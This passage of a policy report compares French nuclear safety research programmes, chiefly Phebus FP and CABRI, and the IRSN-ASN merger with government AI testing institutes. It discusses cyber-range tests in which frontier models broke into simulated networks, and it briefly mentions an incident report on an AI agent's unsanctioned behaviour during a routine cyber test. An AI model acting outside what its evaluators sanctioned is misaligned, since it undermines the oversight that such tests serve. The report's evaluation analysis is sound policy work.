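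Phebus had not been dismantled by the end of 2025, although the Joint Research Centre's database describes it as dismantled. ASNR's *Le démantèlement des installations nucléaires de base* (2026) lists it among eight experimental reactors that were being dismantled or prepared for dismantling at that time. Phebus belongs to the second group, since the CEA plans to start the main work only after a surveillance phase. According to the ASN report for 2024, this phase will last five years from the publication of the dismantling decree, which the government issued on 22 March 2024. The main work should therefore not begin before spring 2029.

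The CEA has already removed much of the hazard. It unloaded the fuel from the core in 2012 and moved it to other installations at Cadarache between 2017 and 2019. It had first planned to use an installation at Marcoule, another CEA site, but that was unavailable. ASNR states that the facility has been empty of all radioactive material since December 2021. This presumably refers to fuel and similar substances, because the same document lists the neutron source once used to start the reactor as still in the pool, awaiting a disposal route. The structures are also still radioactive. The Autorité environnementale gives an estimate of about 9 × 10¹² becquerels (roughly 240 curies) at the start of dismantling, compared with 200,000 curies in the fuel of a single test. About 99% of the remaining radioactivity is in the test cell and the equipment in the reactor pool.

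The plan reviewed in 2021 ran until 2056. The Autorité environnementale asked the CEA to justify taking 33 years for work that, according to the CEA's own file, needed only 16. ASN's *Avis no 2023-AV-0427* (2023), however, found that the proposed deadlines broadly met the legal requirement to dismantle as quickly as possible at an acceptable cost. ASNR explains that dismantling a research reactor usually takes about ten years, but that the CEA has many to dismantle at once and a limited annual budget for it.

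By the end of 2019 the CEA had set aside 113.4 million euros for dismantling Phebus and related obligations. French law makes the operator responsible for this cost, so the CEA bears it rather than the institute that led the experiments. ASN's *Décision no CODEP-DRC-2024-046581* (2024) approved the operating rules for the dismantling phase, which brought the decree into effect. In March 2026, ASNR's *Décision nº CODEP-MRS-2026-019747* (2026) authorized the CEA to change how it manages combustible materials at Phebus and three other installations.

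### The merger into ASNR

In February 2023 the French government unexpectedly announced a reform of IRSN. The law of 21 May 2024 merged most of the institute with ASN, the regulator it advised, and the new authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025. The government's stated aim, given in the law's full title, was to meet the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. OPECST had supported a reform in a July 2023 report, and parliament adopted several of its suggestions.

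The merger split up IRSN. Niel said in OPECST's *Audition conjointe de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2024) that about 1,600 IRSN employees would join 500 civil servants from ASN. IRSN's work measuring workers' radiation doses went to the CEA, and its defence expertise went to the ministry of the armed forces.

Niel also told OPECST that every official audit had found the existing system to be working well. He listed what the reform had to protect, including research, the separation of expert advice from decisions, openness to the public and the ability to keep skilled staff. He recalled that OPECST's own report had mentioned the risk that the project would look like administrative tinkering. Trade unions asked OPECST to hear them, but its vice-president, Pierre Henriet, replied that its task was to examine scientific and technological issues. Henriet also wanted more discussion of the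 money and staff for the merger. La Gazette nucléaire, a newsletter critical of the industry, questioned the choice of ASNR's president, who had headed Andra, the radioactive waste agency whose application for a deep disposal site ASNR would have to judge.

For research, the main objection concerns keeping risk assessment separate from decisions about what to do. Under the old system, IRSN gave its opinion and a different organization decided. ASNR must keep these roles separate through internal rules, with an ethics committee and a scientific committee. The law also changed when expert opinions are published. Durliat (2025) explains in *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* that ASNR normally publishes an opinion together with the decision it concerns. If ASNR consults the public on a draft decision, it publishes the opinion with the draft. Otherwise, the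 public usually sees the experts' advice too late to use it before the decision. Readers can still check afterwards whether the authority followed its experts, but both now answer to the same five commissioners.

Having researchers and inspectors in one organization also makes it easier for them to exchange information and lets ASNR design experiments around its own regulatory needs. Niel said that many nuclear safety authorities fund research but none carries it out, which would make ASNR unique. This may be slightly overstated, since the NEA (2026) describes the NRC as the operator of a joint project on reflooding fuel rods. Still, few regulators have laboratories comparable to ASNR's.

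In November 2024 ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, told OPECST that the draft budget for 2025 was 19.4 million euros short of the 158.1 million that the new authority, ASNR, needed for operations, investment and grants. The shortfall threatened, among other things, research programmes that IRSN had already agreed with partners. According to Durliat, ASNR began with 2,085 staff and a 2025 budget of 380 million euros, including its own income. That total also covers inspections and the rest of the regulator's work, so it does not show whether research funding rose or fell.

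In the debate on the 2026 budget, a committee of the Sénat wanted to prevent ASNR from having to restrain its research spending, and an amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed another 8.7 million euros, including 1 million to help align the employment terms of former IRSN and ASN staff. ASNR also depends on the finances of the CEA, which operates the reactors ASNR uses. In July 2026 a report of the Sénat found that the decline in the state subsidy for the CEA's nuclear research was inconsistent with the planned revival of nuclear power.

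ASNR has kept IRSN's international roles so far. It completed ESTER and is due to share the lead of FORESEEN. Both projects grew out of IRSN's laboratories and earlier partnerships, so they are not yet evidence that a regulator can attract partners to a large new programme.

### CABRI under the NEA

CABRI is the closest comparison with Phebus FP because ASNR again leads research in a reactor that the CEA operates. Researchers there study a much faster kind of accident. If a control rod suddenly leaves the core, for example, the power can surge and heat the fuel so fast that the fuel swells against its cladding and may break it.

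| | Phebus FP | CABRI International Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Accident studied | Core melt | Sudden rise in power |
| Framework | Contract with the European Commission, plus partner agreements | NEA joint project |
| Start | 1988 | 2000 |
| Tests planned | 6 | 12 |
| Tests completed | 5, from 1993 to 2004 | 8, from 2002 to 2025 |
| Longest gap between tests | 4 years 1 month | More than 15 years |

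The partners include safety authorities, nuclear operators and research laboratories. The NEA gives a budget of 74 million euros. Nuclear Engineering International's *France's Cabri research reactor achieves criticality* counts 18 partners from 12 countries when the rebuilt reactor restarted in 2015, while *L'apport des essais CABRI à la compréhension des accidents de réactivité (RIA)* (Busser and Di Salvo, 2026) counts 16. The partnership therefore kept most of its members through a very long interruption, perhaps because they had already invested in the programme and still needed data on newer fuels.

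Work on the reactor caused the interruption. The first two tests, in 2002, used liquid sodium as the coolant. The partners then wanted conditions closer to those in a pressurized water reactor, which meant replacing the sodium loop and renovating much of the facility. The next test was not until April 2018. Technical problems and the COVID-19 lockdowns then stopped testing until September 2022.

The NEA describes a programme of twelve tests, with four still to come after 2025. Busser and Di Salvo, who work for ASNR, describe eight tests in all, the last on 13 October 2025. The programme has evidently been shortened, though neither source explains why. ASNR and its partners are now analysing the data, partly to improve SCANAIR, ASNR's code for this type of accident.

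The merger has given ASNR a new conflict of interest at CABRI, where it now both leads the programme and regulates the reactor. In 1993, by contrast, the regulator licensed a Phebus test that its technical adviser had organized. ASNR says it completed a safety review of CABRI in June 2025, while the tests were still under way, and imposed requirements on the CEA, mainly concerning earthquakes, fire and ageing. These requirements suggest that the review was more than a formality, but the separation between ASNR's researchers and its regulators now depends on its internal rules.

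The reactor may have a further use, since the partners had discussed more tests on advanced fuels. First the CEA must repair the hodoscope, which tracks fuel movement during a test by detecting neutrons from the fuel. Meanwhile, the CEA has proposed running the reactor under reduced conditions to train operators, and ASNR was examining that request in early 2026.

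## What carries over to government AI institutes

Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, and to advise on their risks. Like a nuclear TSO, most of these institutes are public, employ specialists and cannot license or ban a product. They judge the products of large companies, and none of them could do all the necessary research alone. The methods of Phebus FP and SARNET may therefore be useful to them, although some depend on conditions that AI research lacks.

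### The institutes and their powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In July 2026 the government moved it from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, roughly a quarter of IRSN's former budget. Out-Law News reported that the 2025 spending review pledged it £240 million. The latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) does not specify AISI's share.

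The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. In February, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would advocate for US interests and rigorous international evaluation methods. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is probably CAISI's new name.

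| Institute | Place in government | Power over AI companies | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Cabinet Office | None | TSO |
| CAISI (US) | NIST | Issues voluntary guidance | TSO combined with a standards body |
| INESIA (France) | Partnership of existing public bodies | None of its own | Group of TSOs |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | None | Research institute that advises government |
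| EU AI Office | European Commission | The Commission can demand information, test models and impose fines under the AI Act | Regulator with its own experts |

Until 2025, French nuclear safety relied on an institute, IRSN, that gave advice and a regulator that could stop a reactor. For frontier AI, Britain has an institute, AISI, but no such regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. AISI says that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. EDF, by contrast, had to satisfy a regulator that took IRSN's advice, so it had good reason to answer IRSN's questions. The EU AI Office is more like ASNR, because its experts work for the body that enforces the rules.

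Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, drew a different comparison in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that earlier laws had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. A TSO is a closer match, since the inspectors had laws to enforce, while AISI has expertise but no such powers. The match with a TSO and the parallels with particular nuclear practices are this report's own inferences from what the organizations do.

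AISI also works closer to political decisions than IRSN did. Its vice-chair advises the government's AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks, and he asked the institute to publish the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). IRSN, by contrast, published most of its opinions in its later years because a law required it to.

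### Zero Energy as an integral test

AISI tests hacking ability in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack, starting from initial access to the network. These are the nearest AI counterpart to the integral tests at Phebus, because a failure at one stage can stop the rest of the attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

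It then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether a model could discover and exploit an attack path on its own.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, gives 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and says that specialists had spent five months building the range. Faisal also reports that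 the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The number of runs allows a simple estimate of the uncertainty. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of *N* successes in a row is *p* to the power *N*. Solving

p¹² = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 0.78. At 95% confidence, 12 successes are therefore compatible with a model that would fail about one time in five. The Phebus team ran each of its tests only once, so it had no such measure of chance variation. AISI's phrase "every completed run" needs the same care as the crashed calculations in MUSA, because the reason a run stops early may be related to its result.

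The conditions of the test limit what can be concluded from it more than the number of runs does. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, the network had no active defenders, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. That extra access was an artefact of the apparatus, like the rhenium from the thermocouples in Phebus.

Smaller tests help show what the range leaves out. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, includes short challenges that each test one skill, like separate-effect tests. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. A range without active defenders barely tests evasion, so GPT-6 Astra's success in Zero Energy may not carry over to a network whose staff are watching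 for intruders.

### Cost shares in return for data

AISI's Alignment Project is the closest AI counterpart to the cost-sharing in Phebus FP. It funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists the Canadian institute, Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services among the project's funders. Greenberg reported for the news site Digit that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called international coordination necessary because alignment research was not keeping pace with AI development.

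The project pools money from several countries and from industry, as Phebus FP did, but spends it on grants to many teams. This suits a field with many competing ideas. However, governments have less reason to contribute, because researchers usually publish their findings and countries that paid nothing can read them too. The Phebus partners, by contrast, received data that outsiders could not get elsewhere.

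AISI could offer something similar with its cyber ranges, which take specialists months to build. In November 2026 the prime minister said he was opening the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, without asking for money or analysts in return. Under an agreement modelled on Phebus FP, partner institutes would help pay for new ranges, propose changes to them and receive the detailed results. They would also need rules on who owns the results and who may see them. The NEA provides a standing framework for joint nuclear projects, whereas one of the AI institutes coordinates their network.

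### One test, many teams

That network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member. Participation in the nuclear research was less restricted, and a Russian institute helped to interpret FPT0.

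The members have tested models together since November 2024. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean specialists led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises covered ten languages and then agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Like ISP-46, the exercises can show how much a result depends on the team that produces it.

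In July 2026, the network completed guidance based on some of this experience. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose suitable tests, keep settings and scoring comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and record the results. This should reduce the differences between users that were a problem in the nuclear comparisons.

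The joint tests lack predictions. The ISP-46 teams used a theory of the physics to calculate what should have happened in FPT1, then looked for the reasons they were wrong. Participants in the AI exercises measure how a model performs, but they have no comparable theory that the measurement could refute. However, Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI thought the Zero Energy range would hold "for a lot longer".

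Several institutes could record their forecasts and reasons before such a test and compare them afterwards, as the Interpretation Circles did. Forecasting a model's score would take little effort, and nobody would have to share the model.

### Shared software

AISI has come closer to nuclear practice with its Inspect software. Users supply a set of tasks, specify how the model should attempt them and choose a scoring method. The software then runs the model and logs its answers and actions. Two teams that use the same tasks and settings can compare their results directly. The code is open to anyone, whereas IRSN and GRS distributed ASTEC to selected partners. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits across the world have adopted AISI's tools. AISI has since released optstop, which saves computing time by ending parts of a test once the estimates are precise enough.

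However, analysts can use ASTEC to calculate how an accident that has never happened would unfold, while Inspect can only measure models that already exist and cannot calculate how the next one will behave. AI researchers who discover why a model behaves badly have no shared program like ASTEC where they can record the explanation.

### A ranking of open questions

The AI network's list of open questions is much shorter than the one from which SARNET's priorities came. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement, such as stating the purpose of a test before running it, and five open questions:

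- whether tests should start from a theory of how a capability could cause harm
- what evaluators should do first when money and time are short
- what information they should share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them

Members divided some of the work. By July 2026 Singapore's institute had written about testing systems, Canada's about sharing information and France's INESIA about priorities. INESIA advises first asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if those find something. This resembles the nuclear practice of asking how much a phenomenon matters for safety before spending money to study it.

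All five questions concern how to test, not whether members should put more effort into, say, cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. The network has not ranked these risks. In October 2026, AISI published its own list of the technical practices it considers most urgent. For a joint ranking, members would have to say how important each risk is and how well researchers understand it, and record their reasons, as SEAKNOT's participants now do for reactors.

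Such a ranking could go out of date quickly. SARNET revised its priorities after several years and again after Fukushima, but AI institutes might have to revise theirs after every major model release. They could still use the method if they had a few specialists rank a short list of phenomena, rather than hundreds over a long project.

### Staff exchanges

In 2024 the British and American AI institutes agreed to explore exchanging staff, as SARNET had done to train young researchers. The international network of AI institutes regularly meets alongside large conferences, such as those in San Diego in 2025 and Seoul in 2026. Members can agree on principles in these short meetings, but the meetings are a poor way to learn how another team runs a difficult test.

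Many people do move between companies and institutes. AISI's chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count AISI's recruitment of technical specialists among its successes, since the institute pays less than private companies. AISI learns how developers work from these recruits, much as IPSN did from its place inside the CEA, with a similar risk to its independence. Exchanges between institutes would spread the skill to smaller members without that risk, but they might be hard to arrange where the host's staff need security clearance.

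### Models that change within months

The physical properties of reactor materials, such as the melting point of uranium dioxide, don't change. Analysts could therefore return to FPT1 more than two decades later, in MUSA, and still learn something about reactors. But the results of an AI test apply to one model with one set of tools, and the developer may replace that model within months.

AISI's own measurements give an idea of the pace. It uses a quantity called a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded even that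 trend. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of

g = 2^(t/d)

In one year this is a factor of 2.8 with the older estimate and 5.9 with the newer one. Over 49 months, the longest gap between two Phebus tests, the factors would be about 70 and nearly 1,400. A trend is unlikely to continue unchanged for that long, but the calculation shows why a programme with a similar timetable would test models that had long ceased to matter.

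Fixed models would partly solve the problem. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, any institute can keep a copy and repeat a test years later. AISI found in 2025 that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in its cyber tests, and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that the finding might not hold after the latest jumps in capability. Institutes could use open models to develop methods and check one another's results, then apply the methods to closed models. They would still need to verify that a method worked on the newer model, just as nuclear analysts could not assume that a setting fitted to Phebus was right for a whole reactor.

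A run on Zero Energy takes hours, so an institute can repeat it with one condition changed. The Phebus team could not do this because its tests were years apart. AISI could run the same model with and without the extra access, or with and without active defenders, and measure the effect of each.

### Models that companies own

The scarce resource in Phebus FP was a publicly owned reactor, while in AI it is a model owned by a company. AISI has access to some models before their release, but it cannot promise that access to Canada or Singapore unless the developer agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that this way of working has come under threat. If a developer withdrew, the institute would still have its software and ranges, but not the newest model to test in them.

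EDF also owned its reactors and supplied used fuel for FPT4. But the experimenters could melt that fuel without further help from EDF, and the regulator had legal power over the plants. A company that lets an institute test a model remotely can change the model, limit the number of runs or end the arrangement. In his statement of November 2026, the prime minister still only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Governments could make access a legal duty, as the EU has done in part. That would begin to give AI the kind of regulation that nuclear power has, which no agreement between research institutes can replace.

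### Results that are unsafe to share

Phebus partners kept data to themselves for a time, mainly to protect what they had paid for. Some AI results, however, are dangerous to publish. For example, a full record of how GPT-6.2 Astra entered a well-secured network could help a criminal enter a similar one. The Canadian institute therefore argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while using "selective disclosure" for sensitive details such as cyber datasets and ways around a model's safeguards.

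Publication can also spoil an AI test. Publishing the FPT1 results did not change how fuel melts, but developers may train a later model, even by accident, on material that includes the test and its answers. That would raise the model's score without a matching rise in ability. ISP-46 had a weaker version of this problem, because analysts who knew the results could tune their codes, but the measurements themselves remained sound.

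Institutes could share a range under strict conditions, letting partners run it on a secure computer without taking a copy. SARNET's DATANET, in which laboratories controlled access to their own data, is a precedent. But outsiders could not check work done under such an arrangement. The security of the test environment matters too. AISI has published an incident report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber test, and in October 2026 it described new protections for its evaluations.

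### No agreed source term

Nuclear specialists had a common quantity to work on, the source term, whether they studied iodine on paint or designed filters. AI institutes have no comparable quantity that links a test result to harm. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* acknowledges that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how a model will perform in real use.

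For cyberattacks, a very simple calculation of the expected harm *H* would be

H = n × p × c

where *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *c* the average harm from a success. Zero Energy provides an estimate of *p* for one network without active defenders and for models without safeguards. The 12 successes put it between about 0.78 and 1, a difference of less than 30%. The other two factors could be wrong by far more. They depend on how many people would misuse the model, which organizations they would choose and how fast the victims would recover, and an evaluator cannot measure any of these in a cyber range.

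Without a common quantity, it is also hard to tell whether two evaluators disagree. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network every time. Both findings can be right, because "hardened" may mean different things in the two tests. In Phebus, by contrast, two teams that calculated how much iodine reached the containment could compare their answers in grams.

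Institutes probably cannot define a single source term for all AI risks, since a cyberattack and a model that resists human control have little in common. They might agree on separate quantities for narrower risks, such as the cost and time a model needs to compromise a standard set of networks with stated defences. These quantities would not measure harm itself, but institutes could compare them across countries and models. Nuclear specialists had an advantage because they knew from the start that radioactive material would do the damage.
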